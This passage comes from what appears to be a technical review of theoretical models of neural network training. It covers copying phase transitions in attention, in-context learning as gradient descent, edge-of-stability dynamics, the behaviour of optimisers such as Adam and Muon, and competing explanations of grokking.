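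A symmetry also underlies the transition. Reversing the signs of u and c makes no difference if the output weights reverse too. At the transition, u and c take on one of the two possible sign choices, which breaks the symmetry. When more data later make copying useful, c grows and u shrinks, but no symmetry remains to be broken, so the change from equal attention to copying is a smooth crossover.

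Softmax attention has no off state. Its weights always add up to one, which ties u to c and leaves a single order parameter, and equal attention costs nothing because it needs no differences between scores. A simplified calculation shows why copying then appears in a jump. Take the cost to be the square of the score advantage that the preceding token needs, and the benefit to be the square of its attention share, minus the value for equal attention. For 25 positions:

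| Share on the preceding token | Score advantage | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 20% | 1.79 | 3.21 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| 50% | 3.18 | 10.1 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 4.56 | 20.8 | 0.638 | 0.031 |
| 95% | 6.12 | 37.5 | 0.901 | 0.024 |

A small amount of copying brings little benefit relative to its penalty. As the amount of data grows, the benefit counts for more, and a share of about 80% becomes worthwhile while 10% or 20% still is not. The best solution therefore jumps from almost equal attention to strong copying. In linear attention, the ratio of benefit to penalty is highest for very small coefficients, so nothing favours a jump.

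In the full calculation by Lavie and colleagues, S has two minima for softmax attention, which are equally deep at P ≈ 300. For linear attention, the theory predicts the first transition at P ≈ 23 and the start of the crossover at about 322. Elsewhere they place the first transition at about 100, where the trained network already attends equally to all positions. For long sequences, the softmax threshold grows as L ln²L and the linear crossover as L^(3/2)V^(1/2), so softmax attention should need less data to copy once sequences are long enough. At the sizes in the main example, the two need almost the same amount of data and differ mainly in how abruptly copying appears.

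### Checks with sampling and with Adam

The theory describes a probability distribution, so the most direct check is to sample from it. Lavie and colleagues did this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent so that the weights eventually follow the posterior. They also trained networks in the usual way with Adam. With both methods, the measured order parameters followed the predicted curves as P increased. For softmax attention, the copying coefficient jumped at the predicted point, and the loss dropped with it. The predicted boundaries also held across different sequence lengths and vocabularies.

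This numerical match across several quantities and settings is strong evidence for the theory, but the Adam results for linear attention are selective. Some runs ended in local minima, so the researchers trained several networks for each P and reported only those that reached the lowest minimum. The softmax runs did not need this selection. The sampled networks also departed temporarily from the theory near the linear crossover, where the weights fluctuated strongly and took on patterns other than the two the theory covers.

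The network in these experiments is itself a reduced model. Lavie and colleagues show that merging the key and query weights does not affect the initial distribution over attention patterns if the token vectors have many more dimensions than the sequence has positions. This result supports the theory's account of which pattern the data favour, but it does not extend to the path of training, where Zhang and colleagues found the difference.

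Linear attention can also show sharp transitions. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* analyses a linear attention model on regression problems whose answers share a hidden structure, and finds that this structure governs a sharp phase transition in the error on new data. The absence of a jump in copying is therefore weak evidence that other abilities lack one.

### More data is not the same as more training

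Each point on Lavie and colleagues' curves is a separate network, trained to the end on P sequences. The jump at P = 300 means that a network trained on 310 sequences copies and one trained on 290 does not. The jump is not an event during either network's training.

Language models usually see new text at every step, so the data they have seen grow with training time. The result still does not apply to them directly, because a model partway through training has not settled into the best solution for the text so far. With a first-order transition, the old solution can remain a local minimum after a better one exists, just as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. How long training stays at the old solution depends on the optimiser and on the barrier between the two. All the softmax runs found the better solution, so the barrier did not trap them in this small network, but this does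 not show when they crossed it.

A model can also change suddenly during training without a phase transition in the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited data, so the solution that best fits the data never changes. The loss of their linear attention model still has up to D abrupt drops, as the weights leave one saddle after another. *Focus and Dilution* describes similar escapes from saddles in another attention model, where the key and query weights stay close to their tiny initial size throughout the first stage. Linear attention can therefore change abruptly during training even if it changes gradually as the amount of data increases.

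Lavie and colleagues also plotted training paths in terms of u and c. The paths did not follow the slope of S, because gradient descent moves the weights and not the order parameters. So even on a fixed dataset, S can be used to locate the minima but not to predict the path or speed of training.

I think this weakens one of their practical conclusions. They argue that fluctuations grow before a second-order transition, but that a first-order transition gives no warning, which would make the onset of copying in softmax transformers inherently unpredictable. This follows from the theory for a series of models trained to convergence on more and more data. But during a single training run, the weights have to move from the old solution to the new one, and a developer monitoring the run might have some measurement that detects this movement. The theory can't settle whether one does, because it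 leaves out the dynamics.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Work on linear attention also led von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) to claim, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, that a transformer learning from its prompt in effect trains a small model inside its forward pass (the computation of one output).

The algebra is short. Take a linear model w·x with w = 0, and measure its error on the examples in the prompt by (1/2N) Σ_n (w·x_n − y_n)². One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

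w = (η/N) Σ_n y_n x_n = ηβ,

so the prediction for the new input is ηβ·x_q. A linear attention head computes exactly this if its weights multiply to η times the identity matrix. The inputs x_n act as keys, the answers y_n as values and x_q as the query.

The construction shows only that weights implementing a gradient step exist. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on regression prompts and compared it with the construction. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. On larger inputs than those used in training, both layers got worse in the same way. This is very good evidence that the trained layer learns to perform a gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain why by showing that no single layer of linear self-attention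 can do better than such a step on the task it considers.

The match with gradient descent became looser as von Oswald and colleagues added components. Networks with several layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps, but matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. For five layers, this variant needed ten extra fitted numbers. Agreement was worse with softmax attention than with linear attention. When inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, as they would in text, the first layer had to copy each pair into one token. Von Oswald and colleagues could not train a network with linear attention to do this, so they restored softmax in the first layer. Lavie and colleagues later studied this copying step on its own.

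For long prompts, the final prediction in Zhang and colleagues' model is βᵀΛ⁻¹x_q, where Λ is the covariance of the inputs. This is still one gradient step, but with a different learning rate for each direction, which is known as preconditioning. The network learns these rates from the training data as a whole, so they would be wrong for a prompt whose inputs vary in unusual directions. With separate weights, a network partway through training makes no use of the weaker components. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that a transformer's ability to implement an algorithm doesn't establish that training will find the necessary weights.

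### Objections from pretrained models

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning, but suggested that language models use similar mechanisms. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish two hypotheses. The weaker is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The stronger is that this holds for any weights produced by ordinary pretraining, on any well-defined task. They argue that the evidence supports only the weaker hypothesis, because the networks studied were trained only on regression prompts, whereas language models learn to predict text.

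They also object that the construction requires key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, are far less sparse. But sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the token vectors fills the matrices with nonzero entries without changing the computation, and von Oswald and colleagues had already pointed out that only certain products of the matrices matter.

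The order of the examples is a better test. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues reordered eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt, its predictions changed, and they changed more than the predictions of copies fine-tuned on the same examples with SGD or Adam. This rules out an exact equivalence with a full-batch gradient step. An approximate equivalence could still hold, since a language model reads from left to right and cannot use later examples when it processes earlier ones.

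Finally, they compared prompting with fine-tuning on four text classification datasets, using one to eight examples. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between the prompted and the fine-tuned model than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Prompting was usually more accurate. On news classification, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

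These results count strongly against Dai and colleagues' proposal that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the language model itself. They provide less evidence about a small model hidden in the forward pass. Shen and colleagues did not know where such a model would be, so they guessed and fine-tuned the value weights of a single layer, and they acknowledge that they could not search all the possibilities. The low overlap is also hard to interpret, because models fine-tuned with different learning rates or training lengths mostly had little overlap with one another. Low overlap therefore doesn't rule out gradient descent.

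Shen and colleagues concede that their stronger hypothesis may be too strong to be a fair target, and conclude that whether the equivalence holds is still an open question. Later versions of the claim are narrower and closer to real attention. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) keeps the softmax and proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which uses similarities between examples instead of plain inner products.

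For language models, the competing explanation is that the examples mainly help the model recognise a task it already knows. Shen and colleagues favour this reading of their accuracy results, and it fits the evidence on function-vector heads. The two accounts could apply to different prompts, since the model only needs to recognise a familiar task such as giving antonyms, but has to work out a new numerical rule from the examples. In November 2026, Bai and Huang wrote that how transformers acquire this ability during training "remains unsolved".

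## Gradient flow as a stand-in for real optimisers

Nearly all the solvable models in the earlier sections train by gradient flow, which practitioners don't use. They take finite steps, compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, and usually choose an optimiser such as Adam. Near a saddle with small weights, the finite steps matter little. In the two-weight network, one step multiplies the weights by 1 + ηs, while gradient flow multiplies them by e^(ηs) in the same time. With ηs = 0.1, these factors are 1.100 and 1.105, so the plateau lasts about 5% longer with finite steps. Larger errors appear later, once the loss surface is steeper.

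### The stability limit

Take a loss with constant curvature, L(x) = ½Sx². A step of gradient descent gives

x(next) = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

If S is larger than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows. Gradient flow instead shrinks x smoothly, however large the curvature S is. With many weights, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges when it exceeds 2/η.

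Suppose the curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in another. The table shows the distance along the steep direction, starting at 1.

| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Factor per step | Distance after 10 steps | Distance after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 6.2 | 9,100 |

In the shallow direction, both step sizes converge without trouble, but this does not help because the steep direction diverges.

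*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) solves a linear model trained in discrete steps, with a curvature of 1 in every direction. Training converges smoothly when the learning rate η is below 1, oscillates but still converges between 1 and 2, and diverges above 2. A linearised network on squared loss also has a constant Hessian, so it either converges or diverges, whereas full networks can also behave in a third way.

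### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training networks on the whole dataset at every step. It kept rising until it reached 2/η. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the quadratic calculation predicts, and the oscillations grew until the loss went up. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss kept falling over long periods despite many short rises.

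The pattern appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activation functions, and in a transformer trained on text. It also appeared in deep linear networks trained on Gaussian data, so the choice of optimiser matters even when the network is a simplified model. Cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training made the sharpness rise again until it levelled off near the new limit of 300.

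Smaller steps would avoid the problem, but training would take many more of them. In a VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228 under a close approximation of gradient flow, so stable training would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

Gradient flow is still a good model of many networks until they reach the limit. The VGG and two other standard image networks followed it closely up to that point, but the deep linear network and the transformer did not. How soon training reaches the limit depends on the network and the task. Sharpening was weaker in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks, and there is none in the lazy regime at infinite width.

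### How oscillations reduce the sharpness

A quadratic approximation has a fixed curvature, so it cannot explain why training survives. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, added the next term. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point θ along the steepest direction u, with displacement x. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

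The middle term drives the oscillation and changes sign with x. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley and moves the weights towards lower sharpness at every step. This effect gets stronger as the oscillation grows.

Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues reduce the process to two equations:

x(next) = −(1 + ηy)x and y(next) = y + η(α − ½βx²).

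Here α is the rate at which the ordinary gradient raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While x is small, the sharpness rises past the limit. The oscillation then grows, and once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness falls. When the sharpness drops below the limit, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. The equations have the same form as a predator-prey model.

The two-weight network with target s = 1 shows the stabilising part of the cycle exactly. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², but one step of gradient descent multiplies it by

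1 − η²(1 − ab)².

Oscillations therefore make the two weights more equal, and the sharpness at a solution, a² + b², is lower when they are more equal. Start from a = 3 and b = 0.3 with η = 0.25, which puts the limit at 8. Gradient flow would go to a solution with a sharpness of 9.1, where these steps are unstable. Gradient descent does the following:

| Step | Loss | Sharpness of the solution with the current a² − b² |
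|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 0.214 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 0.397 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 0.048 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 6.7 |

The loss rises about eightyfold before training converges to a flatter solution. The sharpness then stays well below the limit of 2/η because nothing raises it again. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that matrix factorisation and two-layer networks often end with such a gap, whereas deep networks finish just below the limit. The paper constructs a simple function on which training also finishes just below the limit, and proves why.

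Damian and colleagues assume that the sharpness tends to rise, and do not explain why it does in neural networks. Their analysis also covers only one unstable direction at a time. When several directions are unstable, the oscillations interact and often become chaotic.

### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid the details of the oscillation by averaging over it. The displacement x averages to zero, but x² does not. If σ² is the average of x², and we count time in steps, the averaged weights follow

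dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

At the edge of stability, the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only σ² = 2α/β, the balance point of the two equations above, keeps it there. The resulting flow, called a central flow, follows the downhill direction with the part that would raise the sharpness removed. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. A more general version handles any number of unstable directions.

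The step size therefore sets the speed of training, as in gradient flow, but also determines which regions of the loss surface are too sharp to enter. Two runs with different step sizes can end at different solutions even without randomness.

Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on six architectures, including a residual network, a vision transformer and a Mamba sequence model. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights over long periods, while gradient flow drifted away once training reached the limit. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations without fitting it to data. From this size they could calculate the smoothed training loss, which exceeds the loss at the averaged weights by σ²/η when one direction is unstable. The numerical match across several quantities is strong evidence that the averaging captures the right mechanism.

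The derivation is informal, however, and the tests used small networks and datasets because central flows require a lot of computation. Accuracy declined with larger step sizes, after large spikes, and as the researchers gradually replaced a smooth activation function with ReLU. It was generally better for squared loss than for cross-entropy. The theory does not yet cover momentum or small batches.

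Averaging also removes some real behaviour. When the sharpness of gradient descent first reaches 2/η, it overshoots and then oscillates, whereas the central flow holds it at exactly that value. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the oscillation its own differential equation, so that the size lags behind the sharpness. This reproduces the overshoot, but the oscillations do not exactly match those of gradient descent.

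These results suggest another possible cause of a sudden drop in loss. The loss along a central flow never rises, but the measured loss can spike and then fall quickly as an oscillation dies out. Reducing the step size helps distinguish this kind of drop from an escape from a saddle. Halving it roughly doubles the steps spent on a saddle plateau, but suppresses the spikes until the sharpness reaches the new limit.

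### Noise from small batches

For SGD, theorists often add noise to gradient flow. Suppose the gradient on a batch of B examples has a random error with covariance Σ/B. Each step then adds η²Σ/B to the variance of the weights. One unit of training time contains 1/η steps, so the variance grows at the rate ηΣ/B. This gives a stochastic differential equation (SDE),

dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) Σ^(1/2) dW,

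where W is a continuous random walk. The noise depends on η and B only through their ratio. Doubling both should therefore leave training unchanged, apart from halving the number of steps. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) describes how researchers derive such scaling rules from SDEs.

Over a fixed training time, averages over many runs of an SDE and of SGD agree up to an error that shrinks with the step size, but individual runs need not match. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) adds that the noise must have the right shape, especially when the dataset is finite.

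In the two-weight network, the gradient for one example with input x and label y is (abx − y)xb with respect to a and (abx − y)xa with respect to b. Both are zero at the saddle, a = b = 0, for every example, so small batches produce no noise there and very little nearby. Noise of constant size would push the weights off the saddle, so a model that assumes it would predict a plateau that is much too short.

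The most direct test is to simulate the SDE with very small time steps and compare it with SGD. Li, Malladi and Arora made this practical for deep networks in 2021. Their method replaces each SGD step with l steps that are l times smaller and increases the variance of the gradient noise l-fold, so the process approaches the SDE as l grows. In their experiments, the SDE captured the training and test performance of common image networks reasonably well. They also derived a condition that must hold for the SDE and the scaling rule to be valid. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) lists a large ratio of learning rate to batch size among the cases where the SDE may deviate from SGD.

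These SDEs can also fail when batches are very large. When the batch is the whole dataset, the noise vanishes and the SDE becomes gradient flow, which stops tracking gradient descent at the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues conclude that these SDEs cannot be accurate for every choice of step size and batch size. The central flow does not solve this, because under SGD the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 experiments confirmed that smaller batches keep the sharpness lower, but no formula predicted where it would end up.

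The evidence is better for plateaus that occur when training starts from small weights, since the predictions of Rawal and DeWeese and of Zhang and colleagues also held with small batches.

### Muon removes the order of learning

Under gradient flow, a linear network learns its strongest mode first, because each mode's weights grow at a rate proportional to the mode's strength. Muon, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4, changes these rates by setting all nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update to approximately one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* builds on earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues to analyse a simplified version without momentum, called spectral gradient descent.

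In a two-layer linear network whose weights start aligned with the modes, both weights of every mode now grow at speed one. Starting from almost zero, they are equal to t, and the mode's strength is t² until it reaches its final value s. The time this takes is √s, so the weakest mode finishes first. With two modes of strength 1 and 0.25, training goes as follows:

| Time t | Mode with s = 1 | Mode with s = 0.25 | Loss |
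|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.457 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.250 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0 |

The loss still falls slowly at first, but there is no second saddle and no plateau that lengthens as the initial weights shrink. Under gradient flow starting from a strength of 10⁻⁴, the same modes would reach half their final values at t ≈ 4.6 and t ≈ 15.6, with a plateau in between.

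In linear attention under the spectral version, components with greater variance still finish first, but the differences are small. For long prompts, learning time is proportional to λ^(−1/3), where λ is the component's variance. A component with a quarter of another's variance takes about 1.6 times as long to learn, compared with 16 times under gradient flow. This calculation assumes that each head starts aligned with one component. Small random weights move towards such a state under gradient flow but not under the spectral version. However, simulations without this assumption also showed all heads learning together.

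### Does the order affect what networks learn?

The same study tested the full Muon optimiser on a convolutional network. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a bright pixel whose position also revealed the label. On images where the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel. When the researchers used a brighter pixel in training, SGD lost its advantage on images without the pixel. This is expected if SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps only when that feature is the right one to learn.

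Learning everything at once had a clearer disadvantage on a task with shared structure. A linear network had to learn one mapping of four numbers across seven input and seven output formats, but it was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, it also learned the other 35, using a hidden layer with a rank of about four. With spectral gradient descent, it fitted the training combinations perfectly but did poorly on the rest.

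The transformer results are less robust. A two-layer attention-only model learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, but not after training with Muon, Adam or its variant AdamW. However, SGD also failed when the researchers used cross-entropy loss or added layer normalisation or MLPs. Ordinary language models use all three, so the result is weak evidence about them.

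AdamW did better on the unseen step size when the researchers switched on the weights gradually, one head after another. This gives some support to the proposed explanation, as it suggests that learning the heads together was part of the problem. However, success depended heavily on the learning rate.

Learning all modes at similar speeds also has advantages. According to the study, Vasudeva and colleagues found that Muon learns rare classes faster, and Shuche Wang and colleagues found that Muon outperforms Adam on facts that rarely appear in the training data. These results also fit the linear theory, because rare items correspond to weak modes, which gradient descent learns last.

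### Adam and the sources of a plateau

Adam is harder to solve because it rescales each weight separately, which mixes the modes. Theorists often replace it with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. In a diagonal linear network, sign descent is identical to spectral gradient descent, and small gradients near a saddle no longer cause small steps, so the plateau disappears.

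Adam has its own edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so its effective steps grow as gradients shrink. As a result, it often reaches the stability limit sooner than gradient descent, and can reach it even on a quadratic loss. The resulting oscillations enlarge the gradients and reduce the curvature, which keeps training stable.

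Sign descent is a poor model of Adam when gradients are noisy. If a weight's gradient averages 0.01 but varies by about 1 between batches, Adam divides the gradient by roughly 1, so the weight moves on average only about 1% of a full step. Plateaus should therefore persist when the useful signal is weak relative to the noise, as with a target that depends jointly on several unknown inputs. The solvable cases above cannot show this because they contain no noise. Language models, commonly trained with Adam, still show a sudden drop in loss when induction heads form.

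| Prediction of gradient flow | SGD with finite steps | Adam and Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Saddles exist where smaller networks fit best | Holds | Holds, but training may not pass near them |
| Smaller initial weights lengthen the first plateau | Holds in tests | Fails in the noiseless models |
| The strongest mode comes first | Holds in tests | Fails in the solvable linear network |
| The difference between layers is constant | Shrinks when steps are large | Fails |
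| The training loss never rises | Fails at the edge of stability | Fails at the edge of stability |

The first row holds because saddles depend on the loss surface, not the optimiser. Adam and Muon also keep identical units identical, so a wide network that starts with identical units can still train like a narrow one. When the weights start out random, Muon enlarges every mode at once and moves away from these simpler, narrow-network solutions.

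Phase transitions in the strict sense depend less on the optimiser, as long as it reaches the preferred solution. For example, the jump to copying that Lavie and colleagues predicted also appeared in networks trained with Adam.

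## Rival explanations of the same curve: grokking and information compression

Reduced models can produce the same training curve from different causes. Grokking, where a network performs well on new examples only long after fitting its training examples, is probably the clearest case. At least five reduced models reproduce it or something close to it, but their proposed causes differ. To choose between them, researchers have to change the proposed causes one at a time and check whether the delay changes as each model predicts.

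### A delay of almost a million steps

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. In the best-known example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the entries it saw. It fitted the training half in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half hardly moved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to get close to 100%.

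Other results from the same experiments limit the possible explanations. The loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. Smaller training sets made the network generalise later. On another task, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing one more percent increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay helped more than any other change, more than halving the data needed compared with most of them, but the million-step run used no weight decay.

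### Weight decay as the cause

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights, their norm w. In their account, a network can fit the training data at any norm above some value w_c, but it performs well on new data only near w_c. A network that starts with a larger norm quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient is then almost zero, and weight decay of strength γ slowly shrinks the norm as w₀e^(−γt). The time to generalise is therefore

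t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

If the norm starts at twice w_c, the predicted time to generalise is about 23 units for γ = 0.03 and 0.7 for γ = 1. In a small teacher-student experiment with doubled initial weights, the time was inversely proportional to γ, as predicted, and the network never generalised when γ was zero. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST by enlarging the initial weights and training on 1,000 images instead of 60,000.

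In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) also rely on weight decay, but they explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises the training examples and one that applies a general rule. The memorising circuit forms first. The general circuit is more efficient (it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights), so weight decay gradually strengthens it at the expense of the other. In their reduced model, each circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, as in the network f(x) = abx, and the general circuit learns slowly because one of its numbers starts much smaller. Grokking disappeared when they made the general circuit less efficient or let both circuits learn equally fast.

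Every additional example makes memorising less efficient, while a general rule already covers it. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has already generalised would lose that ability if training continued on a small enough subset of the data.

### Delays without weight decay

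*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the network first fits the training data in the lazy regime and learns useful features only later. The reduced model is a two-layer network with activation function h + ½εh², trained on the target ½(β·x)², which depends on a single direction in D dimensions. The initial NTK has an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear functions but only 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. A network that stays lazy therefore needs about D²/(2ε) examples to generalise, while one that learns features needs a number proportional to D. For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, these are roughly 10,000 and 100, ignoring constants.

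With a training set between these two sizes, a lazy network can fit the examples but cannot generalise until its features change. It first fits them with linear functions, which are easy to fit with the initial kernel but useless for this target, so the test loss rises before it falls. With far more data, the training and test losses would fall together, and with far less, the network would never generalise.

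In Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, no features change at all. A linear student learns from a linear teacher on Gaussian inputs. The student's error splits into directions, each with its own variance ν in the training set. With learning rate η, the losses are approximately

training loss = average of νe^(−4ηνt), and test loss = average of e^(−4ηνt).

Directions with a small ν hardly affect the training loss but count fully in the test loss, and the student learns them last. Let λ be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For λ below one, the test accuracy reaches 95% later than the training accuracy by about

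Δt = ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

| λ | Test loss divided by training loss, late in training | Delay, in units of 1/η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 380 | 564 |
| 0.99 | 39,800 | 105,000 |

Accuracy here means the share of answers with an error below a small threshold. The test loss falls smoothly throughout, and the network does not change in any special way when the accuracy jumps. Levi and colleagues conclude that a jump in accuracy can be an artefact of how accuracy is measured and need not mark a change from memorising to understanding. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same kind of delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, so the curve is not specific to neural networks.

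The linear model cannot reproduce the rise in validation loss that Power and colleagues saw until about step 100,000 in the original experiment, because its test loss can only fall. Kumar and colleagues deliberately studied grokking in the loss, so a threshold in the accuracy measure cannot explain their results.

### A change in the preferred solution

Rubin and colleagues treat grokking as a first-order phase transition. They train networks with noise until the weights settle into a fixed distribution, and ask which weights are most probable. In one of their models, the target has a linear and a cubic part. At first, no neurons specialise in the cubic part. With enough data or little enough noise, a second minimum becomes equally favourable, and some neurons align with the teacher while the others do not. They compare this mixed phase to droplets of water forming in vapour. Simulations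 of 200 networks agreed well with the theory up to the transition. The networks began to learn the cubic part from about 3,000 examples, whereas the corresponding infinite-width kernel would need around 500,000.

However, the transition depends on the amount of data, the noise or the width, not on training time. One of the approximations also removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory therefore describes a change in features that may accompany grokking but does not predict the delay.

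*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds the missing account of how the network leaves the old minimum. The network stays there until the noise from small batches carries it over the barrier. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. In the simplest case, doubling the batch size would square the waiting time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million. The paper derives this from a minimal model and proposes testing it on the usual grokking tasks. Batch noise cannot explain every case of grokking, because Kumar and colleagues saw grokking under plain gradient descent, which has no such noise.

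| Account | Source of the delay | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Weight decay shrinks the weights slowly | The delay is inversely proportional to weight decay |
| Competing circuits | The efficient circuit forms late | A small enough subset reverses generalisation |
| Lazy to rich | Features change late | A smaller output scale removes the delay |
| Linear estimator | Some directions vary little in the training set | The delay grows sharply as λ approaches one |
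| First-order transition | A specialised solution becomes more probable | Neurons divide into two distinct groups |

### Removing weight decay

The million-step run already shows that grokking does not require weight decay. Liu and colleagues found another example in a network that predicts a property of molecules, and suggested that training had some implicit regularising effect. Their account would still hold if that effect reduced the weight norm. But Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and the weight norm grew while the network grokked. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular addition and subtraction with Adam. Grokking therefore does not require the weight norm to fall.

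Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete because it depends on weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has its own, weaker bias towards the general circuit, which would explain why grokking still happens without weight decay but usually takes longer. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test until someone measures that bias separately. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives weight decay a more limited role. In its analysis, training quickly reaches the lazy-regime solution, and slow norm minimisation then moves the network towards the rich regime.

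Numerical precision can also affect whether a network generalises. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes rounding errors in the softmax, where adding a small number to a very large one leaves the large one unchanged. These errors may therefore be why a network fails to generalise without weight decay. But *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) solves a model that groks without regularisation or rounding errors.

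### Separating the norm from the output scale

The norm could still set the length of the delay in networks where it does fall. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of width 512 with different designs all grokked at a root-mean-square weight of about 0.022 (standard deviation 0.003). Because the norm fell in all the runs, the experiment doesn't show whether reaching this apparent threshold caused the networks to generalise or merely happened at the same time.

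In many networks, larger initial weights produce a larger output, which makes training lazier. To separate weight size from output size, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the output by a constant α and left the initial weights unchanged. This removed the delay in a one-layer transformer and in an MNIST network where Liu and colleagues had produced grokking with large initial weights. On a teacher-student task also taken from Liu and colleagues, reducing α removed the delay and increasing α lengthened it. In a two-layer network, the output grows with the square of the initial weight scale σ, and the amount of feature learning depended on the product ασ².

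This is strong evidence that a large initial norm delays generalisation by making the network lazy. It is weaker evidence about the later part of training, because the transformer experiment used AdamW and followed an earlier set-up in which weight decay matters. Weight decay may therefore still have helped the network leave the lazy regime.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests whether the norm itself causes the delay in grokking, which earlier studies of the threshold had not done. It finds that the norm controls the delay when it sets the scale of the network's output. This effect weakens or disappears in networks with normalisation, where shrinking the weights need not shrink the output. The result fits the lazy-to-rich account well, because the norm matters where it changes the output scale. It also explains why studies of different architectures could reach opposite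 conclusions about the norm.

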